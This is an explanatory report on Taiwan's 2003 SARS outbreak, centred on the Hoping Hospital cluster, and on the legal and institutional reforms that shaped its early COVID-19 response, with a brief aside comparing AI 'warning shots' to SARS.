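# Taiwan's Early Response to COVID-19 and the Legacy of SARS

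## SARS in Taiwan in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China to about thirty countries in 2002 and 2003. Taiwan, an island of some 23 million people off the Chinese coast, had one of the larger outbreaks. Its later record against COVID-19 was far better, and most accounts link that record to its experience with SARS. On 31 December 2019, the day officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan announced a viral pneumonia, Taiwanese officials emailed the World Health Organization (WHO) for more information and that night began health checks on flights from Wuhan, according to *Crafting the Taiwan Model for COVID-19* (2020). Taiwan confirmed its first case three weeks later, and by November 2020 it had fewer than 600 cases and seven deaths. Chang (2020), in *Taiwan's Model for Combating COVID-19*, calls the SARS outbreak "a dress rehearsal".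 On this view, SARS left Taiwan with a command center for health emergencies, wider powers for health officials and a habit of taking reports of strange illnesses seriously. It is harder to tell how much of the 2020 result SARS explains, and any answer has to start with what went wrong in 2003.

### Five weeks of apparent control

A 54-year-old businessman brought SARS to Taiwan on 21 February 2003, when he returned from Guangdong province through Hong Kong. He fell ill four days later but was not admitted to hospital until 8 March, and staff there cared for him with ordinary precautions. On 14 March doctors found that his wife had pneumonia and recognised SARS. The disease spread to her, their son and a physician who stood at her bedside while colleagues put her on a ventilator.

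After that the defences seemed to hold. Taiwan had 764 negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from flowing out into the hospital, and each of its first 23 patients with probable SARS got one. Most staff who treated them wore a second, disposable layer of protective clothing. *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (Twu, Chen and colleagues, 2003), co-written by officials of Taiwan's Department of Health, counted only four infections acquired on the island by 14 April. In early April the WHO moved Taiwan from its list of "affected areas" to a milder category, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, a May 2003 field report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government advertised "three zeros": no deaths, no clusters and no exported cases. A history column in the Taipei Times (2020) dates the boast to a few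 days before the collapse.

Twu and colleagues took a more cautious view than the slogan expressed, noting that health departments elsewhere had thought SARS was under control, only to find that it had spread further than anyone had recognised. Before their paper was published, they added a remark about a new hospital cluster in Taipei, which they called "sobering".

### Hoping Hospital

The cluster was at Hoping Hospital (Heping in some sources), a municipal hospital in Taipei. On 22 April the Department of Health learned of seven SARS cases among the hospital's staff. The CDC investigators traced them to a 42-year-old laundry worker with diabetes who had developed fever and diarrhoea on 12 April. He kept working, slept in the hospital basement and spent his free hours in the emergency department. Doctors admitted him on 16 April with a diagnosis of infectious enteritis and did not suspect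 SARS until two days later. He died on 29 April, and the investigators never learned who had infected him.

Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005), in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, identify a different first patient, a woman whose doctors had reported her as a suspected case on 9 April. She had no known contact with anyone who had SARS, so the reviewers in Taipei did not reclassify her as a probable case until 25 April, the day after the hospital closed. Her case illustrates a bottleneck in classification, since a single committee at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control reviewed the records of every reported patient in the country. When isolation rooms ran short, probable cases likely got priority, and some suspected cases waited for days in observation rooms and emergency departments. Hsieh, Chen and Hsu (2004), in *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003*, concluded from the daily case reports that these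 hospitalized but unclassified patients were a major source of spread. On 10 May three regional committees took over the reviews, and the average wait from diagnosis to classification fell from 8.2 days to 5.7.

Contact tracing had failed by then. Investigators at Hoping Hospital quarantined 61 staff who had links to the known cases. Within 24 hours, ten more cases appeared there, none of them among the 61. The CDC team estimated that 10,000 patients and visitors and 930 staff might have had contact with the laundry worker while he was ill.

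On 24 April the authorities sealed the hospital with patients, visitors and staff inside, and ordered off-duty staff to return. Staff hung banners from the windows and fought with police at the exits. In a diary quoted in the Taipei Times column, the pediatrician Lin Ping-hung described the hospital as "under anarchy" for the first few days and asked why uninfected colleagues could not quarantine at home. A nurse recalled that on the worst ward, half of the 16 nurses on duty were infected at one point, and that by the end two nurses were looking after 16 SARS patients.

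Between 29 April and 8 May, ambulances took 81 SARS patients from Hoping to 15 other hospitals. By 22 May the CDC report attributed 137 probable cases and 26 deaths to exposure at Hoping. It also linked Hoping to outbreaks among staff at eight other hospitals, many of them apparently started by patients who had left Hoping before anyone recognised their illness. Four hospitals, including one with 2,300 beds, stopped emergency and routine services. The sealing of Hoping cannot account for all 137 cases, because SARS took days to produce symptoms and many who fell ill in the first week must have caught it before the doors closed. The published counts do not separate these earlier infections from those that happened after the sealing.

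Hoping Hospital was not unusually careless. *SARS in Taiwan* (Chen, Twu and colleagues, 2005) reports that of the 86 hospitals infection-control teams visited between March and May, only 46 had implemented the WHO's recommendations. Of the 668 probable cases in the paper's data, 56% were hospital-related and another 30% had no known source of exposure.

### Who was in charge

Responsibility for the sealing is still disputed. The Taipei Times column says that the city's SARS task force gave the order. Ma Ying-jeou, then mayor of Taipei and later president, said in a 2021 statement that the central government gave the order and the city only carried it out. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2021) responded that a public television documentary gives a different account.

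The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, censured the city for sealing the hospital without adequate support or internal separation, and for recalling staff without a clear purpose. In a second censure, it faulted the national Department of Health for failing to inspect the designated isolation wards regularly, keep an accurate count of their beds, or promptly make hospitals empty the wards when SARS arrived. Accounts of the impeachments differ. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that a panel voted down the impeachment of three city officials in January 2004, but according to the Control Yuan's own later report, impeachments of two of them, the hospital's superintendent and its head of infectious diseases, passed.

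The Taiwanese policy article *Examining the Historical Memories of SARS and COVID-19 Epidemic Prevention and Control Measures* lists private hospitals that refused patients and rifts between organisations among the memories of 2003. It traces these problems to the lack of a command that could direct several ministries at once. Legislators took steps to correct this in 2004.

Taiwan also fought the epidemic without being a member of the WHO, which does not admit it because China claims the island as its territory. Researchers complained that they could not get virus samples and had to request them through China. WHO experts arrived about fifty days after Taiwan asked for help. *Crafting the Taiwan Model for COVID-19* says they came only after Beijing gave permission, but Taiwan's government denied that China had any part in the decision.

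The missed diagnosis and the slow committee were domestic failures, however, and the WHO should not be blamed for the Hoping outbreak. A team from the US CDC worked alongside Taiwanese officials from 16 March, and Twu and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier outbreaks in Hanoi and Hong Kong had given Taiwan about two weeks' notice. Still, being excluded from the WHO taught Taiwanese officials that in the next epidemic they might again have to manage without timely help from abroad.

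### Counting the dead

The WHO took Taiwan off its list of affected areas on 5 July 2003. Published death tolls for the epidemic differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because the case definition changed. In May 2003 the WHO wanted a definition that would miss as few patients as possible, so a "probable" case required fever, respiratory illness, signs of pneumonia and a plausible exposure, but no laboratory result. In August, after the epidemic had ended, the WHO added laboratory confirmation. Taiwanese experts then reviewed the probable cases and on 18 September kept the 346 with positive tests. The death toll also depends on whether it includes everyone who died with SARS or only those whose recorded cause of death was SARS.

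| Who counts as a case | Cases | Deaths | Fatality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cases reported by 22 May 2003 | 483 | 60 | 12% | CDC |
| Probable cases, whole epidemic, deaths from any cause | 668 | 181 | 27% | Chen and colleagues |
| Confirmed cases, deaths due or related to SARS | 346 | 73 | 21% | Chen and colleagues |
| Confirmed cases, deaths directly due to SARS | 346 | 37 | 11% | Chen and colleagues |

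Some accounts give 71 deaths. Neither definition yields that number, and it looks like a variant of the 73.

The figure of 346 probably underestimates how many people had SARS. The Control Yuan found that laboratories had tested throat swabs from only 84% of reported patients and stool samples from about a fifth. Hsieh and colleagues include later antibody tests, which found another 134 infections and brought the confirmed total to 480. The figure of 668, however, must include many people who had some other pneumonia.

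### What the quarantine found

Besides the hospital measures, Taiwan ran a very large quarantine. The fullest account is the CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, published in July 2003. From 18 March, health officials confined close contacts of patients for 10 to 14 days. From 28 April, they also confined travellers from affected areas for 10 days, including those who had not met anyone ill. Nurses and civil servants checked temperatures and delivered meals, and officials used cameras to monitor some homes. People received about $147 for completing quarantine, and those who broke the rules faced fines of up to about $8,800 and up to two years in jail.

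Of the 131,132 people who went into quarantine, doctors later diagnosed probable SARS in 45, or about one in 2,900. If each person served only ten days, that is one probable case for every 29,000 person-days of quarantine. Including the 88 suspected cases, about one in 450 close contacts had probable or suspected SARS, compared with one in 3,850 travellers. In the later and slightly larger count by Hsieh and colleagues, none of the 95,828 quarantined travellers had laboratory-confirmed SARS. Airport fever checks had a lower yield than quarantine overall, with Chen and colleagues reporting four probable cases among 2.76 million passengers.

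The 45 cases do not show that isolation worked, although Chang reads them as a sign that it did. A low number of cases in quarantine means that most of the people there were never infected. It doesn't measure how much transmission their confinement prevented. A better measure is the share of SARS patients who were already in quarantine when they fell ill, which Hsieh and colleagues put at 24 out of 480, or 5%. Quarantine did some good in those 24 cases, which were diagnosed an average of 1.2 days after symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for the others. SARS patients seem to have been infectious only once they had symptoms, so earlier diagnosis left them less time to infect others.

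Criticism of Taiwan's 2003 quarantine is more about whom it covered than about quarantine itself. *Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) estimated that Taiwan could have confined about 64% fewer people, with little loss of effectiveness, by quarantining only those with a known exposure. Beijing quarantined about 30,000 people, though it had nearly four times as many probable cases as Taiwan, according to the CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Taiwan's broad quarantine also took up the time of health workers, who had to find, feed and telephone the people confined while SARS was spreading in hospitals, and it spread stigma. A head nurse from Hoping told the Control Yuan that after the hospital was sealed, her son's kindergarten put him in a room by himself. The CDC concluded that Taiwan had introduced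 so many measures at once that nobody could tell what any one of them contributed.

### A near-miss for the world, a failure for Taiwan

A near-miss is an event that luck or containment kept from becoming a catastrophe. A formative event leaves lasting laws, organisations or habits that change the response to a later threat. An event can be one without being the other, since people may ignore a narrow escape or learn from a disaster. People debating the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use a third term, warning shot, for a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real.

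The SARS virus was new and killed roughly one in ten of the people it infected. It reached some thirty countries before health authorities stopped it at 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, a near-miss for the world as a whole. In Taiwan, however, defences failed, hospitals spread the disease, and dozens of people died, including nurses and doctors. If SARS shaped Taiwan, it did so through this deadly failure in the capital, Taipei.

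Taiwan had something close to a near miss in the five weeks before the Hoping Hospital outbreak, when any of the imported cases could have started an epidemic but none did. The government responded by claiming "three zeros" and did not count its isolation beds. Anyone who expects a close call with AI to do for governments what SARS did for Taiwan therefore has to specify whether they are comparing it to the escape in March or to the deaths that followed.

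## Laws and organisations created between SARS and COVID-19

The Hoping outbreak led to laws and organisations that Taiwan had lacked, as we would expect if it was a formative event. But Taiwan had more in place in 2003 than the usual account implies, and some of what people now describe as a lesson of SARS was a rule that officials had already written but failed to carry out.

### What Taiwan already had in 2003

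Taiwan's statute on communicable diseases dates from 1944. The 1983 version, published in the Presidential Office's gazette, *總統府公報 第四○八八號* (1983), let senior health officials take direct command of lower health authorities in an outbreak. It also required health authorities at every level to stockpile medicines and equipment. Agencies outside the health service only had to cooperate.

In June 1999 legislators rewrote the statute and renamed it the Communicable Disease Control Act. In *傳染病防治法簡介* (*An Introduction to the Communicable Disease Control Act*), published in Taiwan CDC's bulletin, 楊 (2000) explained that migrant labour, tourism, trade and travel to and from China were spreading diseases faster, and that the old law did not clearly divide the work between central and local government. The new Act raised the number of notifiable diseases from 13 to 38 and let the Department of Health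 add a new disease by announcement. It required the department to designate hospitals with isolation wards and allowed officials to requisition private hospitals and medical staff, with compensation. Eight days later the department merged its epidemic prevention office, quarantine service and institute of preventive medicine into one agency, Taiwan CDC.

National Health Insurance, the single-payer system whose records cover nearly the whole population, had been running since 1995. The regulation on disease surveillance and early warning dates from 10 May 2001, according to the Executive Yuan Gazette's *傳染病流行疫情監視及預警系統實施辦法第六條修正總說明*.

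The law provided for designated isolation wards nearly four years before the first SARS patient arrived in Taiwan. The Control Yuan faulted the Department of Health for not inspecting those wards, a failure of execution that better-drafted laws could only partly fix.

### The emergency statute

After SARS began spreading in hospitals, Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, improvised a SARS committee on 28 April 2003. The committee was set up under an internal guideline and had no full-time staff or budget. On 2 May legislators passed a provisional SARS statute, backdated to 1 March, and the cabinet then renamed the committee to match. The Control Yuan censured the cabinet in its *糾正案文*, criticising it for creating the committee by internal rule without notifying the legislature, later suspending the committee in the same way, and refusing to report to the legislature's oversight committee.

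The statute came with a special budget of NT$50 billion, then about US$1.5 billion, according to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* (an investigation report). The Presidential Office's final accounts, *中央政府嚴重急性呼吸道症候群防治及紓困特別決算最終審定數額表*, show that officials spent NT$23 billion of it, split almost evenly between social welfare and economic development. The statute expired at the end of 2004.

By then legislators had moved its main ideas into permanent law. President Chen Shui-bian promulgated a full rewrite of the Communicable Disease Control Act on 20 January 2004, and a second followed on 18 July 2007. *因應 COVID-19 疫情之法制建構及修法展望* (on the legal framework for COVID-19), by 張 and 蔡 of the Taiwan CDC, traces most of the current framework to these two rewrites. It traces the rewrites to the provisional SARS statute and the International Health Regulations (IHR), the WHO's rules for exchanging outbreak information.

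### How the Act works

The article numbers here follow the current text of the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Communicable Disease Control Act*. The ministry replaced the Department of Health in 2013. Most of the Act's mechanisms were already in the 2004 version, which the Presidential Office's *總統府公報 第六五六○號* (2004) prints in full.

Taiwan's legal response to a disease depends on the disease's category. In 2004 legislators put SARS by name in the first category, beside plague and Ebola, and created a separate class for unknown diseases whose symptoms or response to treatment differ clearly from those of known diseases. Since 2007 the law has had five categories, ranked by fatality, incidence and speed of spread (Presidential Office, *傳染病防治法*, 2007). Emerging diseases belong in category 5, and the ministry can add one by publishing its name in the gazette. An undated list of notifiable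 diseases, *傳染病分類及第四類與第五類傳染病之防治措施*, includes "severe respiratory illness from a novel coronavirus" in that category, which is not the name Taiwan later gave COVID-19.

A disease's category determines what doctors must do and how fast. In 2003 the Department of Health and Taipei's health bureau argued over whether to list SARS under the old category 4. The Control Yuan's *調查報告* on Hoping Hospital covers the dispute.

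A doctor who suspects a listed disease must take precautions against infection at once and report the patient to the local health authority. Doctors must report diseases in categories 1 and 2 within 24 hours and those in category 3 within a week, while the ministry sets the deadline for categories 4 and 5. Doctors who fail to report face fines of NT$90,000 to NT$450,000 (roughly $3,000 to $15,000). Police officers, hotel managers, drivers, tour guides and patients' relatives must notify the authorities within 24 hours if they find a suspected case that no doctor has seen. The local authority must then arrange tests, look for the source and inform the ministry.

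Patients with a category 1 disease go into isolation in a designated hospital at the state's expense. Isolation is optional for categories 2 and 3, and the ministry announces the rules for categories 4 and 5. If isolation lasts more than 30 days, at least two other specialists must review the need for it every 30 days.

Articles 48 and 58 cover people who are not ill. Article 48 lets officials detain a patient's contacts and anyone they suspect is infected, and move them to a designated place for examination or isolation. Article 58 lets officials order travellers from affected areas into quarantine at home or in a group facility. A contact who disobeys can be fined up to NT$300,000. Someone who knows they have a category 1 or 5 disease, ignores instructions and infects others can go to prison for up to three years.

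Before a Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC) opens, local governments carry out most of the response. Under Article 17, if the ministry judges that an epidemic calls for pooled staff and resources, it asks the Executive Yuan for approval to open a CECC and appoints one commander. The commander can then direct government bodies at every level, state enterprises, reservists' organisations and civic groups, and can arrange support from the armed forces.

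While the CECC is active, local governments must follow the commander's instructions when they close schools, limit gatherings or control traffic. Under the same authority, officials can take over hospitals and public buildings, call up medical staff and requisition supplies and vehicles, with compensation. They can have businesses sell the requisitioned goods at fixed prices, and these sales are exempt from business tax and part of competition law. Anyone who hoards such goods to drive up the price faces one to seven years in prison. If a local government fails to do its part, the ministry can do it instead, and in an emergency it can do so without first setting a deadline.

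Two changes to the law's wording since 2004 mattered in 2020 because they gave officials a plain legal basis for acting on an outbreak abroad before Taiwan had a case of its own. The original Article 17 required the ministry to weigh the severity of "the epidemic", but the ministry now weighs "domestic and international" epidemic conditions. Local governments could at first close schools and restrict movement only when a disease "occurs", and now they can also do so when they expect one to occur. Both changes probably came with the 2007 rewrite, because Taiwan CDC's *傳染病防治法*, a list of every amendment, shows no others to these articles up to the end of 2015.

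The Act places very few limits on the commander. A CECC needs only the cabinet's approval, and the ministry is part of the cabinet. Article 17 gives the legislature no vote and sets no date by which a CECC must close. In *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) describe the Act as a deliberate choice to give broad discretion to health experts in the executive branch, and they worry about its effect on a young democracy.

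### The command center

The CECC exists only during an epidemic, but it works from a permanent facility, the National Health Command Center. The government approved the facility on 16 August 2004, according to doc.surf's *Central Epidemic Command Center*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry. It opened on 18 January 2005 in Taiwan CDC's building. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *The National Health Command Center* (2020) presents the facility and the legal basis for the CECC as responses to the 2003 SARS outbreak, when Taiwan had no mechanism for coordinating its agencies.

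The facility houses four command structures, one each for epidemics, disasters involving biological pathogens, bioterrorism and medical emergencies. Taiwan CDC's *NHCC* (2018) describes a situation room, a data center, a room for monitoring the news and space for about 100 people, with radio and satellite phones in case the ordinary lines fail. Staff can see data from National Health Insurance, the national disease statistics and the stockpile systems side by side, and they exchange information with other countries through Taiwan's IHR contact point.

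Between emergencies, the staff monitor the news for outbreaks, train, run exercises and hold regular video meetings with regional offices and local health departments. Officials who talk every week are better placed to run an emergency than a committee formed in the seventh week of an epidemic, like the one the cabinet set up in April 2003. In 2016 Taiwan CDC added an emergency operations center inside the facility, partly to meet international standards that the WHO and others had since developed.

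### Which reform answered which failure

The changes in the 2004 rewrite correspond closely to the failures described earlier. The middle column of the table draws on 楊, the 1983 gazette and the clause that Taipei used in 2003 to confine hospital staff. The last column gives the 2004 text.

| Failure in 2003 | Law before SARS | Law from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could direct several ministries at once | Other agencies had to cooperate with health authorities | A CECC commander directs them |
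| Hospitals refused patients, and SARS spread inside others | Hospitals had a general duty to cooperate | Hospitals must prevent infection on site, accept designated patients and meet standards the government can check |
| Isolation wards were not ready | The Department of Health had to designate wards | The department may also build a medical network that pools staff and facilities |
| Officials confined people under a vague clause | "Other necessary dispositions" | The Act names compulsory isolation |
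| People shunned hospital staff and their families | Patients' names and records were confidential | Nobody may discriminate against patients, people in quarantine, the staff who treat patients, or their families |

The hospital network grew out of the 12 designated SARS hospitals that the Department of Health organised during the epidemic. The department's plans after SARS made this a permanent network of six regions. Under the current Article 14, each region can have its own commanding officer for medical supplies, and designated hospitals that turn patients away risk fines of NT$300,000 to NT$2 million. By 2020 the network had about 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms and 21,000 in other isolation rooms, according to Lin and colleagues. Taiwan had 764 negative-pressure rooms at the start of the SARS outbreak, so this capacity grew modestly, even allowing for the difference between rooms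 and beds, and the new authority to decide which hospital took which patient was a larger change.

Infection control inside hospitals is harder to judge, because inspections could not show in advance whether the rules would work against a coronavirus. Article 32 requires hospitals to follow the ministry's measures and accept inspections, and inspectors can fine a hospital or suspend its operations. Enforcement was needed because many hospitals had neglected the WHO's recommendations in 2003. Legislators revisited the article in June 2013 and December 2015, which suggests that it was still getting attention.

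The central committee that classified patients in 2003 was slow, which did Taiwan serious harm. The 2004 rewrite of the Act left this weakness in place by allowing only the central authority to confirm laboratory results. The current Act also accepts results from laboratories that the ministry has designated or recognised.

The duty to keep a stockpile is older than SARS. By 2004 it applied to hospitals as well as health authorities, and in 2007 legislators made the central government responsible for protective equipment and regular drills too. The Taipei Times reported that the government had 44 million surgical masks in stock on 20 January 2020. That was fewer than two per resident, enough to supply hospitals for a while but not a population that wanted to wear masks every day.

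Temperature screening at airports is the measure least clearly learned from SARS. The Act doesn't mention it, and Article 58 only allows a "health assessment" of people entering or leaving. Taiwan CDC had already taken over port quarantine in 1999, and fever checks found almost no cases in 2003. The useful routine that officials could carry over was meeting travellers from an affected area at the border, questioning them and knowing where to send the sick ones.

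### Interpretation No. 690

Eight years later, a challenge to the sealing of Hoping Hospital by Jou Jing Kai, its head of gastroenterology, reached Taiwan's Constitutional Court. Jou had been ordered back to the hospital on 24 April but did not return until the afternoon of 1 May. He received two major demerits, a fine of NT$240,000 (about $7,000 at the time) and a three-month ban from practising medicine. After losing in the ordinary courts, he argued that confinement in the hospital had deprived him of his liberty under a law too vague to permit it.

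The clause allowed officials to order a person exposed to infection into a designated place or to take "other necessary dispositions", but it did not mention quarantine. In the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No. 690*, published on 30 September 2011, the court agreed that compulsory quarantine deprives people of liberty but upheld the clause on every point Jou had raised.

The judges assessed the vagueness claim by asking only whether it was reasonable to read "necessary dispositions" as including quarantine, because quarantine protects health and is not a punishment. They thought an ordinary person could foresee that meaning in an epidemic, and noted that the provisional SARS statute had explicitly included quarantine, with retroactive effect. They applied a strict proportionality test and found that quarantine for a reasonable period passed because no milder measure would do. They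 also held that health officials could order quarantine without going to a judge first, since they had the expertise and needed to move quickly. Anyone who objected could still challenge the order through administrative procedures.

The second of these findings is the least convincing given the facts. There may in general be no milder measure than quarantine, but something milder than recalling off-duty staff to an infected building, such as quarantine at home, might have worked. However, the court was reviewing the clause, not how the city had used it, and it dismissed Jou's complaints about how the lower courts had applied the law.

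Taiwan's highest court approved the quarantine power but also told the authorities to review the Act promptly. It wanted the Act to set a maximum period for quarantine, specify who orders it and how, and give people a quick remedy and compensation. Article 48 had no maximum period at the start of 2020 and still has none. The 30-day reviews, which were already in the 2004 text, protect patients in isolation, not healthy contacts.

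### Practice between 2005 and 2019

The 2009 influenza pandemic was the first real test of Taiwan's Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC), which met on 28 April that year as the WHO was raising its pandemic alert level. Officials opened another CECC for H7N9, a bird flu that began infecting people in China in 2013, and closed it only with the Executive Yuan's consent, according to references in *Central Epidemic Command Center*. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report* (2024) describes three levels of activation, run by a department, by the ministry or by the cabinet. On 20 January 2020, officials activated the CECC for COVID-19 at the lowest level, with the head of Taiwan CDC in command.

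The clearest case of a correction followed the 2014 dengue epidemic, Taiwan's worst up to that time. Dengue spreads through mosquitoes that breed in standing water, so control depends on inspectors getting into people's homes and yards. The official explanation of the 2015 amendment, *傳染病防治法第三十八條、第六十七條及第七十條修正總說明*, identifies public cooperation as the key to stopping the epidemic. Legislators therefore required employers to give people leave when health officials needed them at home for an inspection, and raised the fines for failing to clear breeding sites.

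It is less clear what the influenza episodes corrected. Legislators amended eleven articles in June 2013, including those on reporting, laboratory testing and hospital infection control. The H7N9 scare that spring may have prompted the changes, but the list of amendments doesn't include reasons, and there was little time to draft a law between the scare and June. The main benefit of those activations may have been practice, since officials had opened and closed a CECC, worked under one commander and learned whom to call.

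These tests were also mild. None required Taiwan to trace and quarantine tens of thousands of people or threatened to close its hospitals, so nobody could know in 2019 whether the new laws and organisations would work under that much strain.

### How much of it came from SARS

The command structure was mostly a result of SARS. Before 2003 health officials could give orders only to other health officials, but after 2004 one person could direct ministries, cities and state companies from a command centre building. The regional hospital network, the explicit quarantine powers and the protections for hospital staff were also responses to specific failures in 2003. But the insurance database, the surveillance regulation, the principle of stockpiling, the power to list a new disease by announcement and the agency that ran the system all predate SARS.

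Taiwan might have built some of the rest without SARS. Taiwan CDC notes a worldwide trend towards emergency operations centers, and the WHO published guidance on them in 2015. The revised IHR of 2005 also pushed governments in this direction, though SARS was a large part of the reason for that revision. If Taiwan had escaped SARS, it would probably have had some kind of command center by 2019, but it would have had it for fewer years and had less reason to put a single commander over the rest of the government.

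There is no direct evidence on why Taiwan's emergency arrangements lasted sixteen years, a long time for such measures, but their legal form must have helped. The cabinet's SARS committee and the special budget were temporary, and both disappeared, while the powers that legislators wrote into the Act would stay in force unless repealed. The CECC also costs little when it is closed. The permanent center shares a building with an agency that has work to do every day, and between 2005 and 2019 an outbreak in Taiwan or China usually justified keeping its staff.

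Politics probably helped as well. The Democratic Progressive Party held the presidency during SARS and through both rewrites of the Act. It lost the presidency in 2008 to the rival Kuomintang's Ma Ying-jeou, a former Taipei mayor, and regained it in 2016. Investigators had blamed both the central government and the city for 2003, so neither party could easily dismiss the reforms as the other's project. Both parties also governed an island outside the WHO. Lin and colleagues argue that this exclusion, reinforced by the memory of how little help came during SARS, produced a lasting policy of "self-help". It remained a reason to prepare even as memories of Hoping faded. The Presidential Office's *總統府公報 第 7431 號* (2019) records a further revision of the Act on 19 June 2019, about six months before the first reports from Wuhan.

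## What Taiwan did in the first fifty days

Taiwan CDC says it learned of COVID-19 from PTT, one of the island's largest online forums. At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, a user called "nomorepipe" posted a chest scan, a laboratory result and a screenshot of messages from China. In the messages, Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, told colleagues about seven cases of SARS linked to the Huanan seafood market. Police detained him on 3 January for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

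At about 3 a.m. a Taiwan CDC doctor shared the post in a private chat group. Published accounts differ on how it reached Lo Yi-chun, the agency's deputy head. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020) that Lo could not sleep and saw it in the chat group. The Taipei Times reported that he often woke at about 5 a.m. to read reports, and implied that he found it then. Borak's *How a Reddit-like forum helped Taiwan prepare early for Covid-19* describes him browsing the forum himself. TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus* says he woke at 6:30 to an alert from his agency's media monitoring unit.

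These details affect how much credit the system deserves. If the post was caught only because an official couldn't sleep, that was luck, whereas a monitoring unit would have caught it regardless of who was awake. The accounts do agree that the post came from PTT and that Lo acted on it that morning. Wei (2022), in Taiwan CDC's own bulletin, also names PTT as the channel.

Lo took the post seriously because the messages looked like a leak from a hospital's internal chat, and because the laboratory report had no date or official stamp, which led him to guess that a doctor had passed it on as soon as the result came in. He told TIME that he suspected a new disease but could not prove from the images that the source was reliable.

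According to the official timeline of Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019), revised in mid-2020, Taiwan CDC contacted its Chinese counterpart at 8 a.m. and also emailed the WHO's IHR contact point. Taiwan's office in Geneva contacted the WHO as well, the Taipei Times reported. At about 1:30 p.m., Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia, seven of them severe, and said it had found no clear human-to-human transmission. Beijing replied that evening with a copy of the announcement and said it had sent experts to Wuhan. The WHO's contact point replied only that it had forwarded the message to its experts. If the post had been a hoax, the inquiries would have wasted a few hours of work and caused Taiwan some embarrassment.

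### Checking the flights from Wuhan

The same day, Taiwan CDC announced that its officers would board each of the 12 weekly flights from Wuhan and check passengers for fever, coughing and laboured breathing before anyone got off. Lee and Chung covered the briefing for the Taipei Times in *CDC to check flights from Wuhan, plays down SARS rumors*. Chou Jih-haw, the agency's head, described the checks as routine. Lo said that if Wuhan's information was accurate, the disease was unlikely to be SARS. The agency, which had learned of the outbreak from an unverified message that morning, also asked people not to forward such messages and warned that spreading false information about an epidemic could bring a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $100,000).

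On 2 January, an advisory committee on influenza met to prepare for the Lunar New Year holiday. It discussed the outbreak in Wuhan and recommended that hospitals report severe pneumonia in people arriving from the city. Taiwan CDC (2020) also advised staff to wear N95 respirators for procedures such as intubation. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) reports that from 5 January, officials asked for reports of anyone with a fever or respiratory symptoms who had been in Wuhan in the previous 14 days, and laboratories tested suspected cases for 26 viruses.

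Early tests found no cases of the new virus. By 9 January inspectors had checked 1,317 passengers and crew on 14 flights. Three people had met the criteria for testing, according to Taiwan CDC's *In response to pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, China and related test results* (2020). Two had ordinary influenza, and the third was waiting for a result. One of the two with influenza had shown no symptoms on the plane, so the inspection could miss infected people. By 16 January, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, inspectors had checked 2,845 people on 26 flights, 13 of whom had symptoms, and all nine people tested for the new virus were negative.

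The inspections could continue through two weeks of negative results because they required only a few officers, delayed passengers briefly, and closed no business. Taiwan also had better information by then, since China had told it on 9 January that the cause was probably a new coronavirus. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) reports that on 12 January Taiwan's own laboratory had a test that took four hours instead of 24. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Chou, worked for Taiwan CDC.

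### The visit to Wuhan

By 6 January the cabinet had told Taiwan CDC to plan a visit to Wuhan, and by 12 January the agency had permission to go, according to *CDC says Taiwan free of cases of Wuhan virus* (Lee, 2020). Doctors Chuang Yin-ching, who led Taiwan's network of hospitals for communicable diseases, and Hung Min-nan of Taiwan CDC made the trip from 13 to 15 January with experts from Hong Kong and Macau.

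Chuang described the main meeting two years later in The Daily Telegraph's *Evasiveness and bad decisions* (2022). Local officials gave an oral presentation without written data. They counted 41 cases, linked 28 to the market and did not explain the other 13. The visitors kept asking about human-to-human transmission from different angles. Chuang pressed the hosts on two family clusters. In one, a man who worked at the market had fallen ill, and so had his wife, who had not been there. Eventually an official from Beijing corrected his local colleagues, telling them that "limited" human-to-human transmission could no longer be excluded. In a similar account to TIME in 2020, Chuang had said that the wife was disabled and could not have gone to the market.

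The two doctors held a press conference in Taiwan on 16 January. In its release, the ministry also did not call the disease contagious. It noted that Thailand and Japan had found patients who had not visited the market, said it could not rule out limited human-to-human spread, and raised the travel notice for Wuhan to the second of three levels. Chuang urged the government to tighten border controls, but he later admitted that he had not expected a pandemic.

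On 15 January, the day the doctors returned, Taiwan CDC listed the disease in category 5 and gave doctors 24 hours to report suspected cases. The listing was the best-known legal step of that week, but the visit had little to do with it because the agency had already planned it. The Standard's *Taiwan to enforce quarantine against Wuhan pneumonia* described the planned listing as a legal basis for measures that might become necessary. The article was written when inspectors had checked only 13 flights, so no later than 9 January.

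### After 20 January

Taiwan activated the CECC on 20 January, the day China confirmed that the virus spread between people. Some sources give an earlier date. DT Next's *Taiwan, WHO spar again over coronavirus information sharing* says an emergency operations center opened on 2 January, and Stanford Health Policy's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command* puts the CECC in "early January". The paper Stanford was summarising gives 20 January, as do Lin, Braund and colleagues and Taiwan's government. An expert committee and a task force were already working before then, which may explain the earlier dates.

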